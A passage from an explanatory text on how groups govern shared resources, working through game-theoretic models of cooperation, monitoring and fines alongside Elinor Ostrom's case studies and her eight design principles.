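| **You work** | 3.5, 3.5 | 2, 5 |
| **You stay home** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, you lose 1 by working whatever your neighbour does, so it makes no difference whether you trust him. In the assurance game, you should work if you think he is more than 60 per cent likely to turn up. In chicken, you should work only if you think he is less than about 57 per cent likely to turn up, because if he does the job, you don't need to.

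In all three games, the canal can stay blocked even if both farmers are rational. In the assurance game, two farmers who would both gladly help may stay at home because each doubts that the other will come. In chicken, one of them ought to give way, but each may wait for the other. If each farmer works with a probability of four sevenths, neither can gain by changing, and nobody comes about 18 per cent of the time.

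### What an institution has to do in each

In the prisoner's dilemma, the farmers have to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 for staying at home is enough, if someone reliably collects it. Parfit calls such remedies political, because they change people's situation, and contrasts them with moral remedies, which change people's motives. He also points out that many people usually have to cooperate to set up a political remedy, which then benefits even those who didn't help, so the farmers may face a second dilemma over who will set up and run the fines.

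In the assurance game, farmers who trust each other need no fine. A meeting at which both promise to come on Tuesday may be enough, since neither has any reason to break the promise if he expects the other to keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma between self-interested strangers, the same promise would have no effect.

In chicken, the farmers need a rule about whose turn it is to work. If they alternate, each averages 3.5, as much as if they always worked together. The roster is also largely self-enforcing, because when it is your turn and your neighbour stays at home, you get 2 by working and 0 by refusing. You might still refuse in the hope that he will do the work for you, so it helps if everyone expects the roster to be followed. In the prisoner's dilemma, whoever's turn it was would lose 1 by working and would need another reason to turn up.

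Real users seldom know their payoffs this exactly, and the game can change as the canal silts up or new farmers arrive. Neighbours also deal with each other repeatedly. Parfit argues that people who will face the same choice an unknown number of times are not in a true prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating today may lead the other person to cooperate tomorrow. He thinks true dilemmas are rare between two people but very common in large groups, where one person's choice is unlikely to affect what most of the others do.

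## How can users' own rules change what it pays to do?

People who share a canal or a fishing ground usually deal with one another for years, so a user who takes too much today can lose by it later. The others may start taking more too, or they may demand a fine. Either threat can make restraint the best choice even for someone who cares only about money, and the figures in the token game are enough to calculate how strong the threat must be. It is harder to explain why selfish people would draw up such rules, keep them when they could gain by breaking them, or spend time checking whether others comply.

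### Supply, commitment and monitoring

In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, Ostrom compares self-governing groups with firms and states. An entrepreneur keeps whatever is left after paying the workers, and a ruler keeps part of what the subjects produce. Both therefore gain by making rules, checking that people follow them and punishing those who don't. A self-governing group has nobody in that position, which leaves three puzzles that Ostrom calls supply, commitment and monitoring.

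Supply means devising the rules. The political scientist Robert Bates pointed out that a new set of rules is itself a public good. Everyone on a canal benefits from a fair rotation, including farmers who skipped the meetings, so each would rather leave the meetings to somebody else. They may also disagree about which rules to have, since turns in proportion to land suit the large farms, while equal turns for every household suit the small ones.

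Commitment is difficult because the temptation to break a promise comes after it is made. A farmer can sincerely agree to a water rotation in spring, when he gives up nothing by agreeing. In a dry July, taking water out of turn may save his whole crop. All the farmers know this in spring, and nobody wants to be the only one who keeps the promise.

On monitoring, the philosopher Jon Elster asked why a selfish worker would ostracise colleagues who refuse to join the union. That worker would bear the burden, while all the members would share the benefit.

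The puzzles make each other worse. If nobody monitors, nobody can rely on a promise, and if promises are worthless, there is no point in proposing rules. Ostrom calls it a sleight of hand when a theorist leaves enforcement to the government without explaining why the enforcer would bother. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, add that people benefit from courts and police whether or not they helped to pay for them, so a society that has them must already have solved a social dilemma. In their view, rational people will cooperate only if the dilemma is part of a larger game. The simplest larger game is the original one played repeatedly.

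### The threat of retaliation

The folk theorem is a general result in game theory about repeated games. Powers, Ekárt and Lewis (2018), in *Modelling enduring institutions*, explain it in terms of the minimax payoff, which is the most a player can get when the others are trying to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. Any outcome that gives every player more than this can be an equilibrium if the players value the future enough, don't know when their dealings will end, and can find out what the others have done.

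Suppose the eight players in the token game have 25 tokens each and agree to put in 4.5 each. Each player then has a surplus of 40.5 cents a round, and one who breaks the agreement can get at most 102.5 cents, by putting in 20 tokens. From the next round on, the others retaliate by permanently going back to the equilibrium of 8 tokens each, where everyone gets 16 cents. Theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

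Let δ be what a cent in the next round is worth to a player now. Keeping the agreement is worth 40.5/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 102.5 + 16δ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays if

40.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 102.5 + 16δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 62/86.5 ≈ 0.72.

The breach brings in an extra 62 cents once and costs 24.5 cents in every later round. The threat is also believable, because 8 tokens each is an equilibrium.

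The value of δ depends partly on how likely the player thinks another round is. A player who values next round's money at 90 per cent of today's, and puts the chance of another round at 80 per cent, has a δ of 0.72 and is only just willing to hold back. Ostrom contrasts village fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same bay, with trawler crews, who can move along the coast when the fish run out. People also care less about next year's catch if they are unsure of having enough food this year or expect outsiders to destroy the resource anyway.

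The calculation assumes that the others notice a breach at once. If they take longer, the cheater collects an extra 62 cents each round until they notice, so only a more patient player will resist cheating.

| Rounds before the others react | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.97 |

The same reasoning extends to resources that grow back. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* cites a proof that users who are patient enough can sustain cooperation over such resources, although several related models assume for convenience that payoffs don't depend on how much of the resource is left.

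The folk theorem explains how restraint is possible, but it doesn't predict restraint. Sufficiently patient players could also settle on 6 tokens each, or on one player putting in 8 and the other seven putting in 4 each. Everyone putting in 8 forever is also an equilibrium. Powers and colleagues therefore argue that institutions both create the conditions the theorem requires, for example by organising monitoring and spreading information about who has cheated, and give everyone the same expectation about which equilibrium the group will play.

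Permanent retaliation would be a bad rule in practice, because a single breach, even an accidental one, would cost seven innocent players 24.5 cents a round forever. Ostrom and her colleagues found no group in the field that behaved this way. Milder threats can work just as well if people are patient. With a δ of 0.9, the threat of going back to 8 tokens for four rounds before resuming the agreement is enough to deter a breach.

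Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) study a forgiving version of the grim trigger in a large population whose members meet at random and see only their current partner's own record. Players stay in good standing until their record shows a certain number of defections. Cooperation can survive under this rule, but only if the gain from cheating a cooperator is small enough compared with the loss from cooperating with a cheat. Cooperation is impossible if people can erase their records.

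### How large a fine has to be

A fine penalizes only the person who broke the rule, and the agreement stays in force for everyone else. If players ignore later rounds, a fine deters the 20-token breach when the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than the 62 cents the breach brings in.

| Chance of being caught | The fine must be more than |
|---|---|
| Certain | 62 |
| 1 in 2 | 124 |
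| 1 in 10 | 620 |
| 1 in 50 | 3,100 |

In theory, all four rows deter equally well, and the bottom row saves the most money on inspections. But a player needs more than fifteen rounds of restraint to earn the 620 cents for its fine. A poor fisher could not pay that much, and his neighbours might pity him too much to demand it. Large fines also make mistakes more expensive. If the monitors fine an innocent player once in a hundred rounds, that player loses an average of 6.2 cents a round with a fine of 620 cents, and 1.2 cents with a fine of 124. Users are usually better off with frequent, cheap checks and fines that people can afford.

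A much smaller fine is enough to deter a smaller breach. One token above the agreed 4.5 brings in an extra 7.6 cents, so if the chance of detection is 50%, a fine of just over 15 cents makes the breach unprofitable on average.

Rules can also reduce the gain from cheating, for instance by limiting the size of boats or nets, though a fisher with a small boat can still cheat. If the players have only 10 tokens each, the most profitable breach brings in an extra 35.75 cents instead of 62. With an even chance of detection, a fine of 71.5 cents then cancels the expected gain, and a δ of about 0.59 is enough under the grim trigger.

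### Paying for the monitoring

Someone still has to keep watch and collect the fines. Leaving that work to others is called second-order free riding, and Elster raised the same difficulty about the union. One remedy is to hire guards, but somebody then has to pay them.

Powers and colleagues model this choice. Their agents decide whether to contribute to a common pool, whether to pay a tax that funds monitoring, and whether to become monitors. To illustrate, suppose twenty farmers share a pool equally, and each can do work that costs 6 and adds 10 to the pool. A worker's share of that 10 is only 0.5, so without enforcement nobody works. A farmer caught shirking loses 20, and checking on one farmer costs 1. If we ignore the 0.5, farmers will work when the chance of a check is above 30 per cent. Monitors therefore have to check just over six farmers a round, at a total cost of just over 6.

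The scheme fails if a voluntary tax funds the monitoring. A farmer who doesn't pay benefits from the monitoring as much as one who does, so nobody pays, nobody monitors and nobody works. The scheme can succeed if the group takes the money out of the pool before dividing it, because then no one can avoid paying. When everyone works, the pool holds 200, and a little over 3 per cent of it covers the checks. In general, the share taken must be more than dC/(as), where d is the cost of one check, C the cost of contributing, a the amount that each contribution adds, and s the penalty.

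Other arrangements make monitoring so easy that it hardly needs funding. Ostrom's example is an irrigation rotation. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the water a little longer, and the next farmer would like to start early. Both are at the gate anyway, and each has a personal reason to watch the other. The rotation at Alanya worked the same way.

Users can also reward whoever catches a cheat, for example by letting that person keep part of the fine. Some users will keep the rules only if others do, and walking along the canal helps them learn whether others are complying, even if they catch nobody.

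### Why some cheating remains

Franz Weissing and Ostrom built a game in which irrigators choose whether to steal water and whether to monitor for theft. How much they steal and monitor depends on the number of irrigators, the cost of monitoring, the gain from stealing, the punishment for it and the reward for catching a thief. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports that the game has many equilibria, and that in some of them monitoring is useless or even makes things worse. In one set of equilibria, the irrigators limit theft without eliminating it, provided that the reward for catching a thief covers the cost of monitoring.

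A much simpler game with two farmers shows why. One can steal water worth 4 and pays a fine of 10 if caught. The other can watch at a cost of 1 and receives 5 for catching a theft. If the first farmer never stole, the second would gain nothing by watching and would stop. The first would then start stealing, which would make watching worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the first farmer steals on one turn in five, and the second watches on two in five.

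If the fine doubles to 20, the second farmer watches on only one turn in five, and the first steals as often as before. The calculation of fines in the token game used a fixed chance of detection, but here a heavier fine leads to less watching. Doubling the reward, or halving the cost of watching, does cut theft to one turn in ten. A group that relies on its members to catch cheats can therefore benefit more from making monitoring easier and more rewarding than from raising fines.

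In the model by Powers and colleagues, everyone can end up obeying the rules because monitors are paid for checking even when they find no violations. The researchers assume that the monitors do check. On a real canal, a guard with a fixed wage and no thieves to catch may fall asleep, so the farmers have to check that the guard is working.

### Reciprocity, reputation and trust

So far we have assumed that users are rational egoists, who care only about their own earnings. Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, argues that a realistic theory needs several types of people, including conditional cooperators, who will do their share as long as enough others do theirs. For conditional cooperators, sharing a canal is an assurance game, in which either general compliance or general cheating can last.

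Suppose 20 farmers share a canal, and each conditional cooperator will keep to the rotation if at least 15 others do. If four of the farmers are egoists who always cheat, each of the other 16 sees 15 others complying, and the rotation holds. With five egoists, each of the remaining 15 sees only 14 others complying, so they all give up. Fines that make one or two egoists comply can therefore preserve the cooperation of the conditional cooperators, who don't need the threat of a fine as long as enough others comply.

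Ostrom concludes that rules about who learns what can be at least as important as rules about payoffs, such as fines, although policymakers have concentrated on payoffs. Conditional cooperators earn more than egoists when people can tell the two apart and choose whom to deal with, but egoists earn more when people know nothing about one another.

Poorly chosen incentives can weaken the motives people already have. Ostrom cites a survey in a Swiss region where officials were looking for a nuclear waste site. About 51 per cent of respondents were willing to have it in their community. When the same people were asked to suppose that parliament would pay residents substantial compensation, only about 25 per cent were willing. Ostrom draws on psychological research to argue that outside incentives weaken motivation when people find them controlling and strengthen it when people find them supportive.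 A fine imposed by outsiders may therefore do less good than the same fine chosen by the users.

In *A Behavioral Approach to the Rational Choice Theory of Collective Action*, Ostrom (1998) puts reciprocity, reputation and trust at the centre of her theory. People learn norms of reciprocity, such as cooperating with those who cooperate. Someone who acts on such a norm gains a reputation for keeping promises. Others then trust that person enough to make agreements they would not risk with a stranger. If the agreements turn out well, trust grows. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, the process can also reverse after a shock from outside. Talking helps people judge whom to trust and lets them scold a cheat instead of abandoning the agreement.

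The theory explains how similar groups with similar resources can fare very differently if their members start with different levels of trust. This also makes the theory hard to test, since a prediction about any one group requires a measure of that initial trust. Reputation also needs more support than the theory might suggest. The philosopher Vanderschraaf simulated a community whose members could pass on information only in private, and found that fear of a bad reputation did not effectively deter people from cheating partners who had kept their side of an agreement. He concluded that reputation works only where the community is organised well enough to produce common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows who cheated and knows that everyone else knows it. A public scolding in Alanya's coffeehouse produces common knowledge, but a rumour passed from boat to boat may not.

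Ostrom's users are closer to the selfish player than they may seem. In her account, people who break a promise feel shame and guilt, and they weigh those feelings against what they would gain. Someone who would rather lose 62 cents than feel that guilt will keep the agreement in the token game even without a fine. *Elinor Ostrom on choice, collective action and rationality* uses Amartya Sen's categories to argue that this is still a version of rational choice theory, in which people's welfare depends on more than what they consume. What Sen calls commitment is a larger departure from self-interest, because it can lead people to act against their own welfare.

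### Is making the rules just another dilemma?

Bates's objection still applies. If selfish users will not limit their catch, it is not obvious why they would organise the limits.

One reply is that organising may take much less effort than its benefits are worth. In the token game, moving from 8 tokens each to 4.5 earns each player an extra 24.5 cents a round. If reaching an agreement takes 100 cents' worth of effort, a player who did all the work alone would recover that amount in five rounds. Each player would still prefer someone else to do it, but doing it alone is better than leaving it undone, so the game is now chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This reply is much weaker for large groups. With a hundred players sharing the same resource, each gains about 3 cents a round from the best agreement, so a lone organiser would need more than thirty rounds to break even, even if organising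 a hundred people took no more effort than organising eight.

Bates himself suggested trust as an answer, drawing on work by the economist David Kreps and colleagues. They showed that cooperation can be rational even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, if the players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. A player can then benefit from showing a willingness to cooperate, in the hope that the other will respond in kind. A group with some history of keeping promises therefore has a better chance of agreeing on rules.

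Ostrom also cites evidence that users who depend on a resource often put a lot of time into designing rules for it, and that players in laboratory experiments pay to fine cheats when the standard theory predicts that they won't. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) write that resource users in many cases make credible commitments without outside authorities. This evidence counts heavily against the claim that self-organisation is impossible, but it doesn't explain how a group starts to organise.

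In the model by Powers and colleagues, full cooperation with paid monitors is an equilibrium, but so is a situation in which nobody works and nobody monitors. The pool is then empty, so there is nothing to pay monitors with. To change that in the example of the twenty farmers, a few people would first have to check on just over six farmers a round without pay. How long they go unpaid depends on the share of the pool set aside for monitoring. At just over 3 per cent, nearly everyone must be working before the pool covers the checks. At 10 per cent, seven working farmers are enough, since they put 70 into the pool and the monitors get 7. Powers and colleagues therefore suggest that a group set the share high at first and lower it later, and note that the surplus could eventually repay the volunteers. Agents who look no further than the current round would never volunteer, so getting started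 requires some people who are either public-spirited or far-sighted. The model also leaves out the bargaining over the share, where Bates's problem arises again.

In other models, the rules themselves emerge. Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, have software agents learn to use a common resource under different policies, set either by a central planner or by the agents' own votes. They find that graduated sanctions, which start low and rise with repeated or serious breaches, can emerge when the planner chooses the policy. The agents who vote have a voting procedure from the start, so that rule does not emerge in the model.

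Real groups seldom start from nothing. The fishers of Alanya already had a cooperative when they began to experiment with their rotation. It gave them a place to discuss rules, though they still had to find ones that worked.

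## What did Ostrom find in commons that lasted?

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, set out to explain why some groups of users keep a shared resource going for centuries while others ruin theirs. She first looked for particular rules that the successful groups shared, and found hardly any. Swiss herders, Spanish irrigators and Turkish fishers had each worked out rules that would have been useless to the others. The similarities were more general. For example, members of every group checked on one another, some by counting cows and others by watching a sluice gate. Ostrom identified eight such similarities and called them design principles.

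### The search for a winning rule

In the early 1960s Ostrom wrote her dissertation on water users near Los Angeles who were trying to keep seawater out of their groundwater. In 1981 a colleague asked her how she knew that their arrangements still worked fifteen years later, and she had no good answer. One of her doctoral students, William Blomquist, checked and found that they did.

A few basins in one part of California could not support a general theory, so Ostrom drew on fieldwork that others had already published. Anthropologists, historians, economists and sociologists had described fisheries, forests and canals in detail, but seldom cited anyone outside their own discipline or region. Colleagues at Indiana University listed nearly 1,000 such cases, and later almost 5,000. Ostrom's team kept studies that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules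 and the results. After screening more than 500 studies, the team had comparable records for 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems.

The team then sorted the rules by what they govern. It identified 27 kinds of boundary rule, which determine who may use the resource. A person might qualify by living in the village or belonging to an organisation. It also identified 112 kinds of choice rule, which determine what a user may do. Most combined a formula for where, when or how to harvest with a basis for applying it, such as the amount of land a person holds. Under Alanya's formula, each fisher moved to the next site every day, and the basis was a lottery for starting places. One boundary rule and one choice rule can be paired in 27 × 112 = 3,024 ways, and the team had coded fewer than a hundred cases, so unsurprisingly no combination stood out as the most successful.

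In her chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, eds., 2009), Ostrom describes weeks of rereading cases and redoing statistics while "thinking that I was a dope". She eventually gave up looking for particular rules and looked for broader features that the lasting systems had and the failed ones lacked.

Ostrom's 1990 book covers three groups of cases. The first consists of mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. The second group, groundwater basins near Los Angeles, was much younger, but Ostrom could find out who had proposed what and who had paid for it. The third group consists of fisheries, basins and irrigation projects that had failed or looked fragile.

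Ostrom counted an institution as robust even if its rules had changed, as long as its members had changed them by procedures they had agreed on in advance. She chose the old cases because they had lasted, so her argument depends heavily on comparing them with groups that failed. If the failed groups had the same features as the survivors, those features could not explain why the survivors lasted.

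### Cows and hay at Törbel

In the 1970s, the anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately, and share the high summer pastures, the forests and the irrigation system. Written records of land holdings go back to 1224. In 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate the shared land. Outsiders who bought a field in the village got no right to the commons unless the existing members admitted them to the association.

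A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter, and Netting found the villagers still enforcing it. Villagers grow the winter hay on their own plots, so a family that wants another cow on the shared grass has to find more hay first. Without the rule, someone could buy cattle in spring, fatten them on the shared grass and sell them before the snow came.

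The rule is also easy to enforce. All the cows go up to hired herdsmen, who have to count them straight away because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows it sent. The count also shows who has sent too many. A local official fines offenders and keeps half the money.

The hay rule limits the herd to what the village can feed in winter, which may not match what the pasture can support in summer. Ostrom reports that the land stayed productive for centuries, but the villagers also weeded and manured the pasture, and late marriages and emigration held down the number of families. The rule probably would not have been enough on its own.

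The villagers deal with timber differently. A forester marks the trees that are ready to fell. Households form teams, cut the trees, stack the logs in roughly equal piles, and draw lots for the piles. Since nobody knows which pile they will get, they have no reason to make one better than the rest. Nobody may cut wood at any other time of year, so a villager felling a tree then is obviously breaking the rules.

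### The water court at Valencia

Eighty-four farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia met in a monastery on 29 May 1435 and approved written rules on who had rights to the water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals and what the fines would be. Some of the region's rules were older than the Christian conquest of the city in 1238. In modern times, the canals from the river Turia have watered 16,000 hectares, and more than four fifths of the farms are smaller than one hectare.

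Most of the time the water is low, and farmers along a canal take it in a fixed order, from the head of the canal to the tail. On his turn, a farmer may take as much as his crops need but may not waste any. If he doesn't open his gate when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. Farmers therefore work near the canal as their turn approaches, and from there they can easily watch whoever is ahead of them. In an extreme drought, the crops in greatest need get water first.

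The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, outside the cathedral. They question the parties in public, without lawyers, and decide immediately. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

The historian Thomas Glick studied the books of fines from Castellón, a district with similar institutions. The books list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the charges and other farmers brought the rest. Ostrom uses these figures to estimate how often people stole water. About 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, or 25,000 chances in total. The books record about 200 illegal takings, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if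 the true rate was four times as high, it was only 3.2 per cent.

The rules allowed heavy penalties, but offenders usually paid only a few pennies, even though stolen water could sometimes save a whole season's crop. Fines that small would not have deterred a selfish farmer. Ostrom's explanation is that most farmers were willing to obey as long as most others did. When the guards fined someone, the offender learned that people were watching, and his neighbours learned that cheats got caught. About two thirds of those fined in a year never appeared in the book again.

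Fear of the neighbours may also have deterred water thieves. Glick found that medieval irrigators were ready to fight at once if they thought their water was in danger, though we cannot tell from the books of fines how many people this put off stealing.

### Two kinds of Turkish fishery

Fishers at Alanya adopted the lottery and rotation after quarrelling over space. According to the SES Library, the number of net fishers had been rising since 1960, and crews were setting their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. The fishers considered the new system fair, and some began to use it for other species outside the main season. Alanya is good evidence that users can devise a clever rule, but its record is too short, compared with those of Törbel and Valencia, to tell us much about whether such a rule will last.

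Two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, suffered from overfishing, and competition among too many boats eliminated the profits, according to a summary of Ostrom's account by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary. Both had more fishers than Alanya, and more varied kinds of fishers. At Bodrum, small-scale fishers were in conflict with large-scale operators. Demand for fish was also growing.

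Bodrum had no effective limit on fishing that both small and large operators accepted. Alanya's system of equal turns at the best sites would have been hard to copy there. Equal turns seem fair when boats are similar, but a large boat can take far more in its turn than a small one. The members of Ostrom's long-lived groups did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity, so none of these groups had to overcome such a division.

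### Pumping under Los Angeles

Near Los Angeles, the same users first failed to manage their shared groundwater and then succeeded, which allows a closer comparison than two different towns would. Rain and mountain streams feed beds of sand and gravel under the area, and cities, water companies, farmers and factories pump the water out. If they pump more than rain and streams replace, the beds can eventually compact and hold less water, and seawater seeps in near the coast.

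In the first half of the twentieth century, California law encouraged people to pump groundwater. Some users acquired rights by taking water continuously, and they could lose their claim if they held back. Nobody knew how much water a basin could supply or how much other users were taking. Lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend their pumping in court later.

In the Raymond Basin, which is inland and covers 40 square miles, users had taken too much water almost every year since 1913. The city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. In Mancur Olson's theory, a group member with so large a stake may pay the full cost of a common benefit. Pasadena did so from 1914 to 1923 by spreading floodwater over the gravel to soak in, and the other producers pumped that water too. In the 1930s the city tried to negotiate a joint reduction in pumping, failed,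 and in 1937 took the others to court.

The court's referee reported in 1943 that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, while the basin could supply 21,900. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) They now knew that they had to cut pumping by about a quarter, and that a judge would decide who lost the water if they could not agree. People who owned land above the basin had one kind of legal claim and those who pumped water for use elsewhere, mostly water companies, had another. Either claim might defeat the other. Ostrom gives a simplified version of the bargaining, with a total of 30,000 acre-feet that has to fall to 22,000:

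| Outcome | Landowners (acre-feet) | Water companies (acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge favours the companies | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

If both sides thought the judge equally likely to rule either way, the landowners could expect 8,000 acre-feet on average and the companies 14,000. A proportional cut gave the companies 800 acre-feet less than that, but it spared them a long trial and the risk of losing 8,000.

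Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their pumping proportionally. One more joined later, and one never did. In December 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on everyone. A state agency checked the pumping, and the users paid two thirds of the cost. They could sell or lease their shares.

West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case. It had about 500 users, and salt water would reach the wells by the shore long before those inland. Three large producers went to court in 1945. The referee eventually put the sustainable yield at 30,000 acre-feet a year. By 1952 the users were taking 90,000, and many could not have supplied their customers after a cut of two thirds. A committee of lawyers and engineers from the users' association proposed shares based on 1949 figures. The shares totalled about 64,000 acre-feet, a cut of 29 per cent.

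The committee also wrote the contract to take effect only once the holders of 80 per cent of those shares had signed, so a company could sign without fear of being the only one to limit its water use. By November 1954 the holders of 82.5 per cent had signed, and the water level soon began to rise.

The inland city of Hawthorne refused to sign and pumped more than before, which saved it at least $100,000 and harmed its neighbours' wells. The others kept to the agreement and sent envoys to persuade Hawthorne, whereas under a grim trigger they would all have gone back to pumping freely. In 1961, sixteen years after the case began, the court bound all the parties to fixed shares.

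Ostrom emphasises that the users designed these settlements themselves. But they did so in court proceedings, with official surveys of the basins and a judge ready to rule if they failed. It is doubtful that 500 users would have managed it without that pressure. The cuts in West Basin still left pumping at about twice the natural supply, so the users needed imported water. They set up special districts to refill the basins, and a line of wells along the coast injected fresh water to keep seawater out.

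### The eight design principles

In 2009 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that assessed Ostrom's list. They proposed splitting the first, second and fourth principles, each of which combined two separate conditions, and Ostrom adopted the change.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | People know who is entitled to use the resource and who is not |
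| 1B. Resource boundaries | People know where the resource ends and its surroundings begin |
| 2A. Fit with local conditions | Rules on use and upkeep suit the place and the society |
| 2B. Fit between use and upkeep | Those who benefit more also contribute more |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them |
| 4A. Monitoring users | The users, or people answerable to them, check what everyone takes and contributes |
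| 4B. Monitoring the resource | The users, or people answerable to them, check its condition |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start very low and rise for repeated breaches |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby |
| 7. Recognition of rights | The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Where the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work |

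**User boundaries (1A)** let people keep the benefits of limiting their own use. If strangers can use the pasture, their cows eat the grass that one family spares. At Törbel, the association controlled who joined, and buying land did not by itself make anyone a member.

**Resource boundaries (1B)** let users know what they are managing. The pumpers in the Raymond Basin could not agree on a cut in pumping until the referee had worked out how far the basin extended and how much it could supply. Drawing a boundary on a map is not enough if users don't know about it. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom cites a survey of a farming community beside the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, in which almost 80 per cent of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its limits.

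Separating these two principles also helps answer an objection from people who study African herders, that clear boundaries may be the wrong advice where territories overlap and shift with the rain. A group can have first claim to its home pasture and a recognised right to use a neighbour's in a drought. Its members then know who may graze where, even without fences.

**Fit with local conditions (2A)** makes a rule worth obeying, because a rule that fits badly wastes water or lets crops die. In Valencia, farmers take turns, and each takes water until his fields have enough. Murcia and Orihuela are drier, and each farmer there gets water for a fixed time. In Alicante, where a dam from 1594 stores the water, farmers can check how much the reservoir holds and then buy hours of water at a Sunday auction. This auction would suit a river without a dam poorly, because a farmer could pay for an hour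 and get almost no water.

**Fit between use and upkeep (2B)** keeps people contributing, since those who do much of the work for little of the water tend to give up. Ostrom's example is a federation of nine irrigation associations in the Philippines, whose members have to rebuild a dam after floods. The shares of work and water are close, though not equal:

| Associations | Share of labour and materials | Share of water |
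|---|---|---|
| Three largest contributors | 48% | 55% |
| Three middle contributors | 30% | 25% |
| Three smallest contributors | 22% | 20% |

Moving some water downstream would increase the total harvest. But the downstream farmers would then owe more work, which they might not be able to do. When a researcher asked members about their main irrigation problems, none complained about how they divided the water.

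**Collective choice (3)** lets the people who see a rule failing change it, as the fishers of Alanya did. They are also more likely to think a rule is fair if they had a say in it. The way a group votes affects how quickly it adapts. When rising wages in Switzerland made shared work more expensive, villages that required unanimity were slower to change than others.

**Monitoring users (4A)** reassures people who will limit their use only if others do. It works best if somebody also watches the monitors. In Valencia, guards watch the farmers, who pay their wages and watch them in turn. A syndic who treats people unfairly can lose his job.

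**Monitoring the resource (4B)** is a separate task, because a resource can be overused even when everyone obeys the limit, if the limit is too high. When wells on the coast of West Basin turned salty in the early 1940s, many producers thought the problem was local. In 1944, a study that nine coastal cities had arranged with government agencies found that no barrier kept seawater from the rest of the basin.

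**Graduated sanctions (5)** get an occasional offender to follow the rules again without alienating him, and reserve severe penalties for people who keep cheating. In Japanese mountain villages, detectives on horseback patrolled the shared land. They might demand some cash and sake for a minor offence, while the worst offenders faced ostracism or banishment. One detective caught thirty villagers, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles before the official opening day because they thought the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

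Villagers were sometimes even more lenient. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one of these villages took wood illegally at night, and witnesses said nothing because they knew how desperate their neighbours were. The villagers still tried to limit the damage, and the commons survived.

**Conflict resolution (6)** is necessary because even simple rules are ambiguous. If every household must send one person to clean the canal, it is unclear whether a nine-year-old counts. If some families send children and nobody objects, the others will soon keep their strongest workers at home too, and the canal will stay dirty. Valencia's farmers can take such a dispute to the water court within a week.

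**Recognition of rights (7)** stops people who dislike a local rule from asking the government to overturn it. A group without official standing may need unanimous consent to change its rules, since one outvoted member could call in the authorities. The farmers of Alicante lost their dam to the Spanish crown in 1739, got it back in 1840, and won the right to choose their own officers 25 years later. Their system survived, so losing recognition does not always end a commons.

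**Nested enterprises (8)** deal with problems that affect more than one small group. Farmers on one canal can settle their own turns, but they cannot decide how much water the next canal should get. In Valencia, the seven syndics meet after the court session to decide when to start low-water procedures. Some of the few Swiss pastures with reported overgrazing were shared by several villages that had no common rules for them.

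The principles also depend on one another. Ostrom describes each user as promising to obey the rules, except in dire emergencies, if the others do the same. Without monitoring, nobody could tell whether the others were obeying. If the penalties were harsh, a farmer who took water in one real emergency might turn against the whole arrangement.

### What Ostrom did not claim

Ostrom found these principles by looking back over many cases, and did not offer them as a blueprint. A village could copy Törbel's hay rule exactly and gain nothing if its cattle graze outdoors all year. Nor did she think that the herders and irrigators had the principles in mind. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, she compares these people to artists who paint well without having studied the principles of art. The word "design" misled many readers, and she later suggested that "best practices" might have been a better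 term. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, a short statement from her research centre at Indiana University, now uses that phrase.

Ostrom's claims in 1990 were cautious in other ways. She called the list of principles speculative and was not yet willing to argue that any of them was necessary for success. She called the long-lived institutions successful but did not claim they were the best possible. She also did not think that users usually succeed. In her view, the old cases prove that robust self-government is feasible but do not show how likely it is.

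The principles also do not explain why some groups organise in the first place. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, treats that as a separate question. Each user compares the benefits expected under new rules, B_N, with those under the old ones, B_O. The user gains from a change only if

B_N − B_O > C₁ + C₂ + C₃,

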